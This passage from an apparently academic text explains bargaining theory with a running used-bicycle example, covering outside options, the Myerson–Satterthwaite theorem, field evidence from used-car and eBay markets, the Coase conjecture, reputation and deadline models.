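| 1 | 67% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 50% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 33% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

When each round costs 3, the buyer without an alternative leaves after four failed rounds, and the buyer with an alternative leaves after two. When the buyer without an alternative leaves, they would still gain from any price below 100, and there is still a one-in-five chance that the seller would accept 80. The walk-away point here is a point in time, and it depends on costs and beliefs as well as on the reservation price.

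If rounds are free and the outside option is worth zero, the rule gives the buyer no reason to leave early. The expected gain from another round is then 10q, which is positive as long as a deal is possible. Discounting makes a later gain smaller but never turns it into a loss. The buyer should therefore stay until the deadline, even when a ZOPA is very unlikely, while refusing any price above 100. If there is no deal, the buyer ends up with zero whether talks stop after one round or at the deadline. Even a valuable alternative is no reason to leave early if it will still be available at the end and worth as much. It becomes a reason if it may disappear or if waiting for it is costly.

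Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1987), in *Incomplete Information Bargaining with Outside Opportunities*, use similar reasoning to construct a full equilibrium. A seller makes offers to one buyer at a time, without knowing the buyer's limit, and can abandon that buyer for another. Each refusal makes the seller more pessimistic about what the current buyer will pay, until a new buyer is the better prospect. The seller may therefore leave a buyer even when both know that a deal would benefit them.

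### When a threat to leave is credible

A party may also threaten to leave to get a better price. Following Schelling, Binmore and colleagues argue that the other side can ignore such a threat unless carrying it out would be in the threatening party's interest. For example, the buyer who can get the bicycle elsewhere for 85 might say, "Come down to 75 or I'm going." If the seller holds out for 81.05, the buyer gains 15 by leaving and 18.95 by staying, so the seller can safely ignore the threat. If the buyer could get the bicycle elsewhere for 75, the threat would be credible, but it could only bring the price down to 75, because at that price the buyer has nothing to gain by leaving.

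These results assume that the buyer can leave only after refusing an offer from the seller, so the seller always has a last chance to keep the buyer. Binmore and colleagues think this fits face-to-face haggling. In a 1987 paper, Shaked considered markets where people make binding deals quickly by telephone. There, a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, and can present that offer as final. Shaked found some equilibria in which the other side believes the offer is final and others in which it does not.

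When the bicycle buyer has an alternative at 75, the price is 75 under the face-to-face rule, but it can be lower, such as 64 or 72.22, if the buyer can leave only after the seller refuses the buyer's offer. If the seller believes that every offer from the buyer is final, the buyer can offer 60 and the seller will accept, because refusing also yields nothing. A seller who goes first can then ask no more than 64, since the buyer can wait a round and gain 40, which is worth 36 today. The buyer's threat to leave if the seller refuses 60 is credible because staying is no better than leaving, which is worth 25. Staying would show that the "final" offer was a bluff, and the parties could then move to a different equilibrium, in which the seller asks 72.22. The buyer would gain 27.78 one round later, which is also worth 25 now. In that equilibrium, the seller expects the buyer to leave after a refused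 offer only about one time in six.

In *Opting Out*, Sloof (2005) tested the effect of this timing in an experiment comparing "bazaars", where only the party responding to an offer can leave, with "high-tech markets", where the proposer can also leave after a refusal. Theory predicts that whoever makes the first offer gets significantly more in a high-tech market. The results confirmed this once Sloof allowed for a sizeable group of subjects who disliked unequal outcomes. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* considers a worker who has a better offer from another firm and can leave after either side's proposal is rejected. When both sides are patient enough, any wage between the outside offer and the entire net surplus can be an equilibrium, and in some equilibria the worker leaves.

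Buyers' beliefs can also decide whether a take-it-or-leave-it price is credible. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, suppose a seller with a limit of 60 can switch buyers at no extra cost, each buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 90 to 100, and everyone has a discount factor of 0.9. In one equilibrium, buyers expect the seller to stay after a refusal and ask 90 in the next round. Even a buyer with a limit of 100 would then refuse 94, because waiting for 90 is worth 9 today and paying 94 gives only 6. The seller therefore asks 90 from the start. In another equilibrium, buyers expect the seller to leave after a refusal, so they accept any price up to their limit. The seller asks 94.35, which a little over half of them accept, and moves on after a refusal. The seller's average gain, allowing for delay, is 31.89, compared with 30 in the first equilibrium.

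If finding the next buyer takes extra time, the seller's threat to leave is weaker. The seller then has to become more pessimistic about the current buyer before leaving is worthwhile, and may ask a high price first and then offer the same buyer a lower one before giving up. Wickelgren shows in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* that having somewhere else to sell can even hurt a seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit, because it can stop a buyer with a low limit from proving it by waiting.

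## Why deals fail when reservation prices are private

With complete information, the bicycle buyer and seller agree at once, because each can work out what the other will accept. When each knows only their own limit, either can often get a better price by pretending to have a tougher one. As a result, some deals that would have suited both never happen.

### Why each side exaggerates

Suppose each party's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 120, independently of the other's, and both parties know this. The seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 100. They use the sealed-offer rule described earlier, which sets the price halfway between the bid and the ask. If both parties always offered their true limits, they would make every deal that has a surplus and no others, and this pair would trade at 80.

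However, the buyer can gain more by bidding below their reservation price. Against an honest seller, an honest bid of 100 succeeds 75 percent of the time, at an average price of 85. Counting failures as zero, the buyer's average gain is 0.75 × 15 = 11.25. A bid of 80 succeeds only half the time, but the average price falls to 70, so the average gain rises to 0.5 × 30 = 15.

Each side can always gain by exaggerating a little. If a buyer whose limit is 100 bids slightly less, the buyer pays less in every sale that still happens and loses only those at almost exactly 100, which would have brought the buyer almost nothing. A seller whose limit is 60 has the same reason to ask for more. When both exaggerate, the bid can fall below the ask even though the buyer's limit is above the seller's.

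### Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium

How far each side should exaggerate depends on how far the other does. Chatterjee and Samuelson solved this problem in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. To simplify the algebra, let the buyer's limit v and the seller's limit s each be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

Suppose the seller's ask rises in a straight line with s, starting from a lowest ask of a. A buyer who bids x then succeeds with a probability proportional to x − a. The average ask among successful cases is (a + x)/2, so the average price is (3x + a)/4. The buyer chooses x to maximise

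(x − a) × (v − (3x + a)/4).

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = 2v/3 + a/3. By the same reasoning, if h is the highest bid that any buyer makes, the seller's best ask is 2s/3 + h/3.

It remains to find a and h. The lowest ask comes from a seller with s = 0, so a = h/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with v = 1, so h = 2/3 + a/3. Together these give a = 1/4 and h = 3/4, and the equilibrium offers are

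bid = 2v/3 + 1/12,

ask = 2s/3 + 1/4.

For sellers with limits above 3/4, the formula gives an ask below their own limit. These asks never lead to a sale, because no buyer bids that high, so such sellers could just as well ask their true limit.

The bid reaches the ask only when the buyer's limit v exceeds the seller's limit s by at least 1/4. On the bicycle scale, which is 80 wide, that is a gap of at least 20. The buyer bids two thirds of their own limit plus 20, and the seller asks two thirds of their own limit plus 33.33.

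| Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Ask | Bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 73.33 | 86.67 | Sale at 80 |
| 60 | 85 | 73.33 | 76.67 | Sale at 75 |
| 75 | 90 | 83.33 | 80 | No sale, surplus of 15 lost |
| 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 | No sale, rightly |

Let g be the gap v − s. Positive gaps occur with density 1 − g, so the gains from all feasible deals average ∫g(1 − g)dg from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. In equilibrium, deals happen only when g is at least 1/4, so the average gain is the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84 percent of the total.

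The share of feasible deals lost is much larger than the share of gains lost, because the deals that fail are the least valuable ones. A deal is feasible half the time but takes place only 9 times in 32, so 44 percent of feasible deals fail. On the bicycle scale, the lost deals would have been worth 9.5 on average, compared with 40 for the completed ones.

After the negotiation between limits of 75 and 90 fails, the parties can work out what they missed, because each offer reveals the limit behind it. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, calculate that 7 of every 32 negotiations fail this way, and object that the rules then require both sides to walk away from gains they know exist. Real hagglers would try again, but if they expected a second chance, they would exaggerate more in their first offers. Spreading talks over time turns some of the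 failures into delays but does not recover the loss.

The straight-line strategies are not the only equilibrium. If every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks 1, nothing is sold, but nobody can do better by changing only their own offer. If everyone expects a price of 1/2, buyers with higher limits bid 1/2 and sellers with lower limits ask 1/2, which secures 75 percent of the possible gains. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria, with efficiency ranging from the best attainable down to zero, and calls this discouraging for practical use. In the eight laboratory experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, however, subjects captured a large part of the gains, and their behaviour broadly resembled the straight-line equilibrium.

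### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Perhaps the sealed-offer rule is simply a poor one, and a cleverer procedure would lose nothing. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can achieve this under the following conditions:

- One seller owns a single indivisible object, and there is one possible buyer.
- Each party knows its own limit but has only probabilities for the other's, and the two limits are statistically independent.
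- Each limit can fall anywhere in an interval without gaps, and the two intervals overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a deal is possible.
- Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.
- Each party's strategy is a best response to the other's.
- Taking part is voluntary, so a party that knows its own limit must not expect to lose on average.
- No outsider adds or removes money, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

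Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands if and only if the buyer's limit is higher than the seller's. This is true even though the condition on voluntary participation is weaker than individual rationality as defined earlier, because it allows an occasional bad price if the average is acceptable.

The proof applies to every possible bargaining procedure, including weeks of haggling, because it uses the revelation principle. Take any procedure and any equilibrium of it, and imagine a coordinator who asks both parties for their limits in private, then plays their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither party gains by lying to the coordinator, because it would then also have gained by playing differently in the original procedure, which is impossible in equilibrium. The proof therefore only has to cover procedures in which both parties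 report their limits honestly.

If limits again lie between 0 and 1 and some such procedure achieves every feasible deal, a buyer with limit v trades with probability v. A buyer with a slightly higher limit could imitate this one, trade just as often on the same terms, and gain the difference in limits on each trade. For honesty to be worthwhile, a buyer's average gain must therefore rise with the limit at a rate equal to the probability of trading. A buyer with a limit of 0 gains at least zero, so a buyer with limit v must gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. By the same reasoning, a seller with limit s must gain at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. The two parties together need an average gain of at least 1/3, but all the feasible deals create an average of only 1/6.

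The numbers change with other distributions, but Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the parties' claims always exceed the available surplus when the intervals overlap. Reducing the chance of trade reduces these claims, so the best procedure gives up deals with small surpluses. When both limits are uniformly distributed over the same range, no rules can give self-interested bargainers larger total gains than the straight-line equilibrium, which achieves 84 percent of the possible gains.

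### What happens when a condition fails

An outside sponsor can restore efficiency with a subsidy, which must cover at least the shortfall of 1/6, or an average of 13.33 per negotiation on the bicycle scale. Whenever the buyer's reported limit is higher than the seller's, the sponsor can charge the buyer the seller's reported limit and pay the seller the buyer's. Our buyer would pay 60, our seller would receive 100, and the sponsor would add 40. Neither party has a reason to lie, because its report doesn't affect its own price.

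Myerson and Satterthwaite find that a broker makes the most profit by allowing a sale only when the buyer's limit is above the seller's by at least half the range, which is 40 for the bicycle. Our pair would just qualify, but the buyer would pay 100, the seller would get 60 and the broker would keep the other 40.

No subsidy is needed if the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible reservation prices do not overlap. For example, if every possible seller would take 80 or less and every possible buyer would pay 80 or more, a fixed price of 80 always works. Efficiency is still not guaranteed, because one side may earn more by risking some deals. In the earlier example, the buyer's delegate could have secured every deal by offering 90, but a fixed price of 70 earned the buyer more.

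Gaps between the possible limits can also help. In a counterexample from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's limit is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. If the price is set at 2 and either side can refuse, every feasible deal happens. But if each limit can also fall anywhere between its two values, even with a small probability, some feasible deals fail.

Ausubel and colleagues report that efficient trade may also be possible when the two parties' reservation prices are correlated. Each party's reservation price then gives some information about the other's, and the rules can include side bets on what the other party will report. With suitable odds, an honest party breaks even on these bets on average, while a liar loses. Such schemes require everyone to know the exact correlation and accept the bets, so they seem impractical for ordinary sales, such as that of a used bicycle.

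Whether a deal fails also depends on what the parties are uncertain about. If they know each other's limits but not each other's patience, they can trade at a price between the limits. Trade is harder when the seller knows something about quality that affects the buyer's valuation. Suppose the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the bicycle is always worth 1.5 times that limit to the buyer, who cannot observe it. Every deal would create a surplus. But a price of 80 attracts only sellers with limits up to 80, whose bicycles are worth 60 to the buyer on average. The same problem arises at every price, and Ausubel and colleagues show that no procedure can produce any trade unless the multiple is at least 2.

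More competition quickly reduces the gains lost because reservation prices are private. When m buyers and m sellers trade at a price that balances their reported supply and demand, the amount by which they misstate their reservation prices shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, and the lost gains shrink roughly in proportion to 1/m². Joint ownership can remove the loss. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* describes a bidding game that gives the asset to the partner who values it most and leaves no partner worse off for taking part.

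### Lost deals in real markets

Outside the laboratory, it is difficult to tell a lost deal from one that was never possible, because the records do not contain the parties' limits (Larsen 2019, *The losses from failed negotiations*). *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen 2020) infers information about these limits from the American wholesale market for used cars. Dealers bid in an auction, and if the highest bid is below the seller's secret reserve, the auction house mediates by phone between the seller and the highest bidder. The auction prices show how buyers value the cars. The auction price also serves as the opening offer, and the seller's response to it puts bounds on the seller's limit, since a seller who accepts must value the car at no more than that price.

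The data cover about 265,000 attempts to sell a car between 2007 and 2010. About 35 percent of the negotiations fail. Larsen estimates that 17 to 24 percent of all negotiations fail even though the buyer values the car more than the seller does, which is at least about half of the failures. The loss is 12 to 23 percent of the possible gains, or $422 to $1,139 per negotiation for cars sold by dealers.

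Very little of this loss is unavoidable under the theorem. The best possible procedure would lose only $9 to $59 per car, because most sellers' limits lie well below most buyers' and few pairs are close enough for exaggeration to matter. Larsen suggests that the rest may come from the alternating-offer format, an inefficient equilibrium, or the ideal procedure being too complicated to use, since everyone would have to know the distribution of limits and trust the rules. In the sealed-offer model, 44 percent of feasible deals fail, but only 16 percent of the gains are lost. By contrast, Larsen's estimates for dealers' cars imply a loss of 21 to 26 percent of feasible deals and 17 to 23 percent of the gains, so the deals that fail are nearly as valuable on average as those that succeed.

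Larsen's estimates assume that the parties' private valuations are independent once they have all seen the car. They also leave out what the parties do after the talks fail, so a later sale may recover part of the loss. The auction selects a keen buyer, and with a randomly chosen one the estimated loss rises to between 39 and 45 percent of the gains.

Consumers seem to lose more deals than car dealers do. Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, studied 12,012 negotiations over 36 products on eBay, where a buyer can make an offer below the listed price. For one popular phone, 27.6 percent of negotiations ended in a deal, but the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 50.8 percent, so at least 46 percent of the feasible deals failed. Across products, this lower bound ranges from 18 to 54 percent, with a median of 37 percent.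 It is higher when sellers have more reviews or buyers have more experience, which suggests that lost deals are not mostly beginners' mistakes.

Some of the loss can still be avoided. *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, by Larsen, Lu and Zhang, found that the best telephone mediators in the used-car market were 22 percent more likely to close a deal than the weakest, mainly because they helped the parties agree faster. Laboratory subjects who can talk to each other sometimes exceed the theoretical maximum, according to work by Valley and colleagues that Larsen cites. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that people mislead whenever it is profitable, and many do not.

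### Judging a negotiator who fails to close

A negotiator can miss a feasible deal without making a mistake. In the table above, the buyer with a limit of 90 who bid 80 and the seller who asked 83.33 were both following the best available strategy. The pair lost 15 by not agreeing, but neither could have known this when making an offer, because neither knew the other's limit.

A higher deal rate can be a sign of worse bargaining. Suppose our buyer, with a limit of 100, faces sellers who follow the straight-line strategy. An honest bid of 100 closes every feasible deal, which is 75 percent of all negotiations, and earns 7.5 on average. The equilibrium bid of 86.67 closes half of all negotiations but earns 10 on average. Scoring buyers by deal rate would therefore rank the honest bidder higher, even though that buyer earns a quarter less.

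When an evaluator scores a pair of negotiators together, total gains are a sensible measure, but they should be compared with the most that two self-interested parties could achieve. That maximum depends on how the evaluator draws the parties' limits. It is 84 percent of the possible gains when the limits are drawn from identical uniform ranges, and nearly all of them with limits like those of the car dealers. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem as context for its finding that even the strongest language models leave some gains unrealised. The theorem is relevant, but it establishes only that some loss is unavoidable, and we can't tell how much of the models' loss is unavoidable without calculating the maximum. In *Used Car Salesbots?* none of it is, because the seller's limit always comes from the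 lower part of a price band and the buyer's from the upper part, so the price at the boundary suits every pair. The models' deal rates of 97.5 to 100 percent are therefore what two competent bargainers could reach without revealing anything.

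## Why rational bargainers concede over time

In Rubinstein's model, a buyer and seller who know each other's limits agree on the first offer. Real hagglers start far apart and close the gap in steps, even though each step takes time. A seller who will eventually accept 80 might first ask for 95, then 88, then 82. Theorists have found several reasons why a rational bargainer might accept this delay, and in all of them at least one party hides its limit, its deadline or how stubborn it is.

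### Lowering the price to sort buyers

Suppose both parties know that the seller's limit is 60, but only the buyer knows the buyer's limit, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 140. Only the seller makes offers. The seller can ask one price now and, if the buyer refuses, a final price in a second round. Both parties have a discount factor of 0.9.

The algebra is simpler if we measure prices from the seller's limit in units of 80, so that the buyer's value v lies between 0 and 1. Buyers with high values accept the first price, p₁, so a refusal tells the seller that v is below some cutoff c. In the last round the seller then faces a buyer whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to c, and the most profitable price is p₂ = c/2. A buyer exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between the two rounds:

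c − p₁ = 0.9 × (c − c/2), so p₁ = 0.55c.

The seller's average gain is

(1 − c) × 0.55c + 0.9 × (c/2) × (c/2).

The first term is the chance of a sale in the first round times the first price. The second is the chance of a sale in the second round times the lower price, discounted. The sum is largest at c = 0.55/0.65, or about 0.846, which gives prices of about 0.465 in the first round and 0.423 in the second.

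The seller of the bicycle first asks 97.23 and, if refused, 93.85. Only buyers with limits above 127.69 accept the first price. Our buyer, with a limit of 100, would gain 2.77 from it but refuses, because the second price will leave a gain of 6.15, worth 5.54 today. In what economists call screening, the seller concedes because the refusal shows that the buyer's limit is at most 127.69.

The seller would do better without the option to concede. A seller who could commit to a fixed price of 100 would gain 20 on average, compared with 18.62 here. Buyers who expect a price cut wait for it, so the seller has to lower the first price too.

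### The Coase conjecture

More rounds make the seller's problem worse. In 1972 Ronald Coase argued that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose nearly all power over the price, because buyers could wait for later price cuts. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985) proved a formal version of this argument in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*. They also point out that, under one technical assumption, a seller facing many buyers with different values has the same problem as a seller facing one buyer whose value is unknown.

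Nancy Stokey had earlier found a simple equilibrium for the example with no last round. In every round, the price is a fixed fraction of the highest value the buyer could still have, and the buyer accepts with probability equal to that fraction. With discount factor δ, the fraction is √(1 − δ)/(1 + √(1 − δ)), or about 0.24 when δ is 0.9.

| Round | Asking price | Limits of the buyers who accept |
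|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.22 | Above 120.78 |
| 2 | 74.60 | 106.18 to 120.78 |
| 3 | 71.09 | 95.08 to 106.18 |
| 4 | 68.43 | 86.65 to 95.08 |

Our buyer refuses twice and buys at 71.09. The seller's average gain falls to 9.61, less than half of what a fixed price of 100 would earn. If rounds are shorter, so that δ is 0.99, the seller opens at 67.27 and gains 3.64 on average. As δ approaches 1, the opening price approaches 60, the seller's limit, and nearly all buyers accept almost at once.

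Screening therefore explains slow concession only when something slows the offers. A seller who can revise the price every minute has little to concede, because buyers lose almost nothing by waiting for the next revision.

Gul and colleagues prove the conjecture for general distributions of values, provided that a buyer's decision depends only on the current price. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Jean Tirole published a closely related result in 1985. If every possible buyer values the good at clearly more than it costs the seller, that condition on buyers' decisions always holds, and bargaining ends after a finite number of rounds. In an example from Gul and colleagues, half the buyers value a good at 3 and half at 1, the seller has no costs, and a gain loses half its value with each round of delay. The seller asks 2 and then 1. A buyer who values the good at 3 gains 1 by accepting at once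 and would gain 2 by waiting a round, which is also worth 1 today.

When some buyers' limits are barely above the seller's, as in the bicycle example, there are infinitely many equilibria, even with evenly spread values and patient bargainers. In some of them the seller can hold a higher price, because any departure from it would shift everybody to an equilibrium worse for the seller. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere later showed that such equilibria can leave the seller with a large part of the gains.

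### How an outside option restores the seller's power

A weak outside option has no effect on the price in Rubinstein's game, but even a tiny one can greatly change the outcome when only the seller makes offers and the buyer's value is private. Board and Pycia (2014), in *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*, show that if the buyer can leave for an alternative in any round, the seller charges the monopoly price in every round in the unique equilibrium.

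Fanning (2022), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the coase conjecture*, explains why buyers with an outside option would not stay after refusing the first offer. Suppose each buyer can leave for something worth 1, so a buyer's reservation price is 1 less than the bicycle's value to that buyer. Suppose also that some buyers refuse the first offer and stay, and let L be the lowest reservation price among them. The seller will never ask less than L, since everyone still there would pay it. The buyer whose reservation price is L can gain at most 1 from staying, and only after a delay, so that buyer should have left a round earlier. The same argument applies to the buyer with the next-lowest reservation price, and so on until nobody stays. With no outside option, the argument fails, because a delayed gain of zero is no worse than an immediate one.

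A seller who knows that any buyer who refuses the first price will leave has no reason to plan a price cut. If the bicycle's value to the buyer is again equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 140, the seller asks 99.50 and gains 19.50 on average, about twice as much as when buyers had no outside option. A buyer who values the bicycle at 100 leaves and gets 1 from the outside option. Without that option, the same buyer would have paid 71.09 in the third round, a gain worth 23.42 after discounting for the delay.

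Board and Pycia offer this as a foundation for the usual assumption in search models that shops don't haggle. But as Fanning points out, the result relies heavily on the buyer never making an offer, since a buyer who could make a counteroffer might have a reason to stay. It also implies that buyers who already knew their values and could take the alternative before talks began would never enter them. And if some buyers have no alternative, there are several equilibria, including ones with low and falling prices.

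How the alternative arrives also matters, as it did with complete information. Fanning cites work by Ilwoo Hwang and Fei Li in which the buyer's alternative arrives by chance and the seller can see when it does. Buyers then have a reason to stay until it arrives, and the Coase conjecture can hold again.

### Waiting as evidence of a strong position

A buyer with a low limit wants the seller to know it, but every buyer would like to claim one. Delay can make the claim believable, because a buyer who expects a large gain loses more by waiting.

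Say the buyer's limit is either 100 or 70 and the seller's is 60. If the seller is sure of the buyer's limit, they split the surplus, at 80 or at 65. A buyer with the higher limit who speaks up at once pays 80 and gains 20. By passing for the other type, that buyer could pay 65 and gain 35. Waiting is convincing only if it makes the imitation unprofitable:

0.9ⁿ × 35 ≤ 20.

A buyer with a limit of 100 who speaks at once pays 80 and gains 20. Staying silent for five rounds to imitate a buyer with a limit of 70 would be worth 20.67, so five rounds are too few to deter imitation. After six rounds the imitator's gain is worth only 18.60, so the buyer with a limit of 100 prefers to speak at once. The buyer with a limit of 70 waits the six rounds and gains 5, worth 2.66 today, because speaking earlier would mean a price of 80, which is above this buyer's limit.

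Admati and Perry (1987), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, let the bargainers choose how long to wait between offers and found equilibria with this kind of delay. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium that satisfies a plausible restriction on beliefs involves delay. Unlike the delay in the screening model, this delay doesn't disappear when offers can follow each other quickly, because the buyer still has to wait long enough to eliminate a certain fraction of the imitator's gain. In the example, that takes the same amount of time however short the rounds are. If each round were a tenth as long, the buyer would stay silent for 54 rounds instead of six.

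The example assumes that the seller can't make a new offer while the buyer waits. Otherwise, the seller would be tempted to offer 65 as soon as the buyer had waited long enough to seem short of money, and a buyer who was only pretending to be short of money would then lose less by waiting.

In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, Cramton (1992) constructs an equilibrium in which both limits are private and both sides use delay in this way. A bargainer who expects a large gain is more impatient and concedes earlier. Every deal with a positive surplus eventually happens, but only after a delay that reduces its value. The inefficiency caused by private information therefore comes from delay rather than missed deals, which is consistent with the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

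### Pretending to be stubborn

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) offer another explanation, which applies even if the two sides know each other's limits. They suppose that each side has some chance of facing an obstinate opponent, who demands a fixed share, accepts any offer of at least that share and always refuses less. An ordinary bargainer can pretend to be obstinate, but any compromise would reveal the pretence.

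Let the limits be 60 and 100, and suppose the seller has demanded 90 and the buyer 70. Each has a 10 percent chance of being obstinate. Time is continuous, and gains lose value at a rate of 10 percent per round-length of waiting. The seller can give in, accept 70 and gain 10. Or the seller can hold out a moment longer in the hope that the buyer will accept 90, which would raise the gain by 20. If the buyer gives in at a rate λ, the seller is indifferent when the benefit of waiting equals its cost:

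20λ = 0.1 × 10, so λ = 0.05.

In equilibrium the buyer therefore has about a 5 percent chance of giving in per round. If the buyer gave in faster, the seller would hold out for certain. If the buyer gave in more slowly, the seller would surrender at once, and then the buyer would have been better off waiting. The seller's position is the mirror image, so the seller also gives in at a rate of 5 percent. For demands of shares αᵢ and αⱼ, with αᵢ + αⱼ > 1, party i gives in at the rate

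λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − αᵢ)/(αᵢ + αⱼ − 1),

where rⱼ is the other party's discount rate. The formula contains the opponent's impatience because it is the opponent whom party i has to keep indifferent.

Obstinate bargainers never give in, so the longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. In the example, this probability rises from 10 percent at the start to 27 percent after 20 rounds and 74 percent after 40. It reaches 100 percent for both parties after 46 rounds, because anyone who might give in would have done so by then. Talks last this long only if both parties are obstinate, which happens one time in a hundred.

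Delay reduces both parties' expected gains even though they nearly always reach a deal. An ordinary seller is indifferent between waiting and giving in at the start, so the seller's expected gain is only 10, as is an ordinary buyer's. An even split would have given each of them 20.

The seller does better with a more moderate demand. If the seller asks 80 while the buyer still insists on 70, the buyer has more to lose by waiting, because accepting now would bring a gain of 20. To keep the buyer indifferent, the seller must give in at a rate of 20 percent per round, while the buyer's rate is now 10 percent. A seller who is expected to give in quickly but doesn't will soon look obstinate. At these rates, the buyer would become certain that the seller is obstinate after 11.5 rounds, while the seller would need 23 rounds to become certain about the buyer.

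Abreu and Gul show that both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment. If the seller's got there first, an ordinary buyer would concede immediately, so the seller would have stopped conceding shortly before to benefit from this. To make up the difference, the party whose reputation grows more slowly must sometimes concede at the very start. Under the formula in Levin's (2006) lecture notes, also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, the buyer accepts 80 immediately with a probability of 68 percent. The seller's expected gain is then 16.84, compared with 10 from demanding 90.

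If only one bargainer in a hundred is obstinate, the chance of immediate surrender rises to 90 percent. When obstinate bargainers are extremely rare and make many different demands, the delay vanishes, and each party's gain is inversely proportional to its discount rate. With equal rates the price is 80, as in Rubinstein's game with very short rounds. So reputation explains long standoffs only if obstinate people, or people who might be obstinate, are reasonably common.

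One advantage of this result over the screening models is that the exact order of offers doesn't affect the outcome once the parties have made their opening demands, as long as both sides can make offers often. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, added obstinate types to a laboratory bargaining game and found that subjects imitated them, broadly as the theory predicts.

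Fanning combines obstinate types with private values and outside options in a paper whose final version appeared in 2026. Suppose the bicycle is worth at least 80 to every buyer, and the weakest outside option is worth 1. If obstinate types are rare and demands and values vary enough, the seller can charge at most about 70, and the buyer accepts or leaves almost at once. This ceiling is the seller's limit plus either the weakest outside option (1) or half the difference between the lowest buyer value and the seller's limit (10), whichever is larger. The price is therefore well below what Board and Pycia's model would allow, but the seller keeps some power, and some buyers leave even though a deal would have benefited both sides.

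### Deadlines

Deadlines can also delay concessions for a long time. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, study software negotiators that divide a known surplus, each with a firm deadline that the other doesn't know. They can make and accept offers at any time. In the only equilibrium outcome, both wait until the first deadline arrives, and the party with that deadline then concedes the whole surplus.

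If the bicycle seller must leave by three o'clock and the buyer by four, nothing happens until three, when the seller accepts 60. A compromise at noon fails because it would reveal who is in a hurry. A buyer who offers 80 must be worried about an early deadline, since one who could stay until evening would rather wait for the seller to give up. The seller therefore expects to win by waiting. If the seller accepts anyway, the buyer learns that the seller was in even more of a hurry and that 80 was too generous.

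Sandholm and Vulkan find that in most cases discounting and risk aversion do not affect the outcome, because the deadlines override them. In Rubinstein's game, by contrast, a small change in patience moves the price by several units. Their result depends on the deadlines being both firm and secret.

The pattern is milder when both sides know the deadline. In the two-round screening example, the last round is in effect a deadline. About 15 percent of negotiations end with a sale in the first round and 42 percent in the last, because the seller's final price is a credible take-it-or-leave-it offer. In Fuchs and Skrzypacz (2013), the seller can revise the price almost continuously until a fixed date. Some buyers accept at every point before then, and a whole group accepts at the last moment. The worse the consequences of missing the deadline, the more deals are made and the larger the proportion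 made at the last moment.

Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker reported a similar pattern in laboratory bargaining in 1988, with a striking number of agreements coming in the final seconds before the deadline. They called this the deadline effect. Their subjects shared a known deadline, so the experiments don't test Sandholm and Vulkan's prediction about secret deadlines. Last-second agreements also don't by themselves show that one side surrendered.

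### What hagglers on eBay do

Most of these models predate large-scale data on haggling. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) studied haggling over more than 25 million eBay listings. One third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as models with complete information predict. Most of the rest ended in delayed agreement or no agreement, which fits models with private information better.

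Other results also go in the direction that theory suggests. Bargainers with better outside options or more bargaining power get better deals. Bergemann and colleagues summarise the study as finding that patient buyers pay less, sellers' offers fall over time and buyers' offers rise. A seller who screens buyers would lower prices over time, but the simple screening model has no counteroffers, so it can't explain why buyers raise theirs.

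Backus and colleagues identify several patterns that existing models don't explain. Concessions are gradual, and one side's concession tends to prompt one from the other. This reciprocity is hard to explain as strategic reasoning about private limits. If a buyer raises an offer from 65 to 78, the seller should suspect that the buyer's limit is high and hold firm, but sellers on eBay tend to lower their price too.

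The reputation model also predicts the wrong path of offers. Its bargainers hold their opening positions until one gives in completely, so the price is always one of the two original demands. One side also gives up everything in Sandholm and Vulkan's model. Signalling by delay can explain a long silence before a serious offer, but not a series of small steps, unless each step has its own delay. These models are more useful for explaining when a bargainer gives in than how far an offer should move.

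Some eBay negotiations fail after several offers, which Backus and colleagues count as another puzzle, though it seems less serious than reciprocity. In the earlier model of a seller who can switch buyers, the seller may try a high price, then a lower one, and then give up on that buyer. An eBay buyer can also keep looking elsewhere during the talks and find something better.

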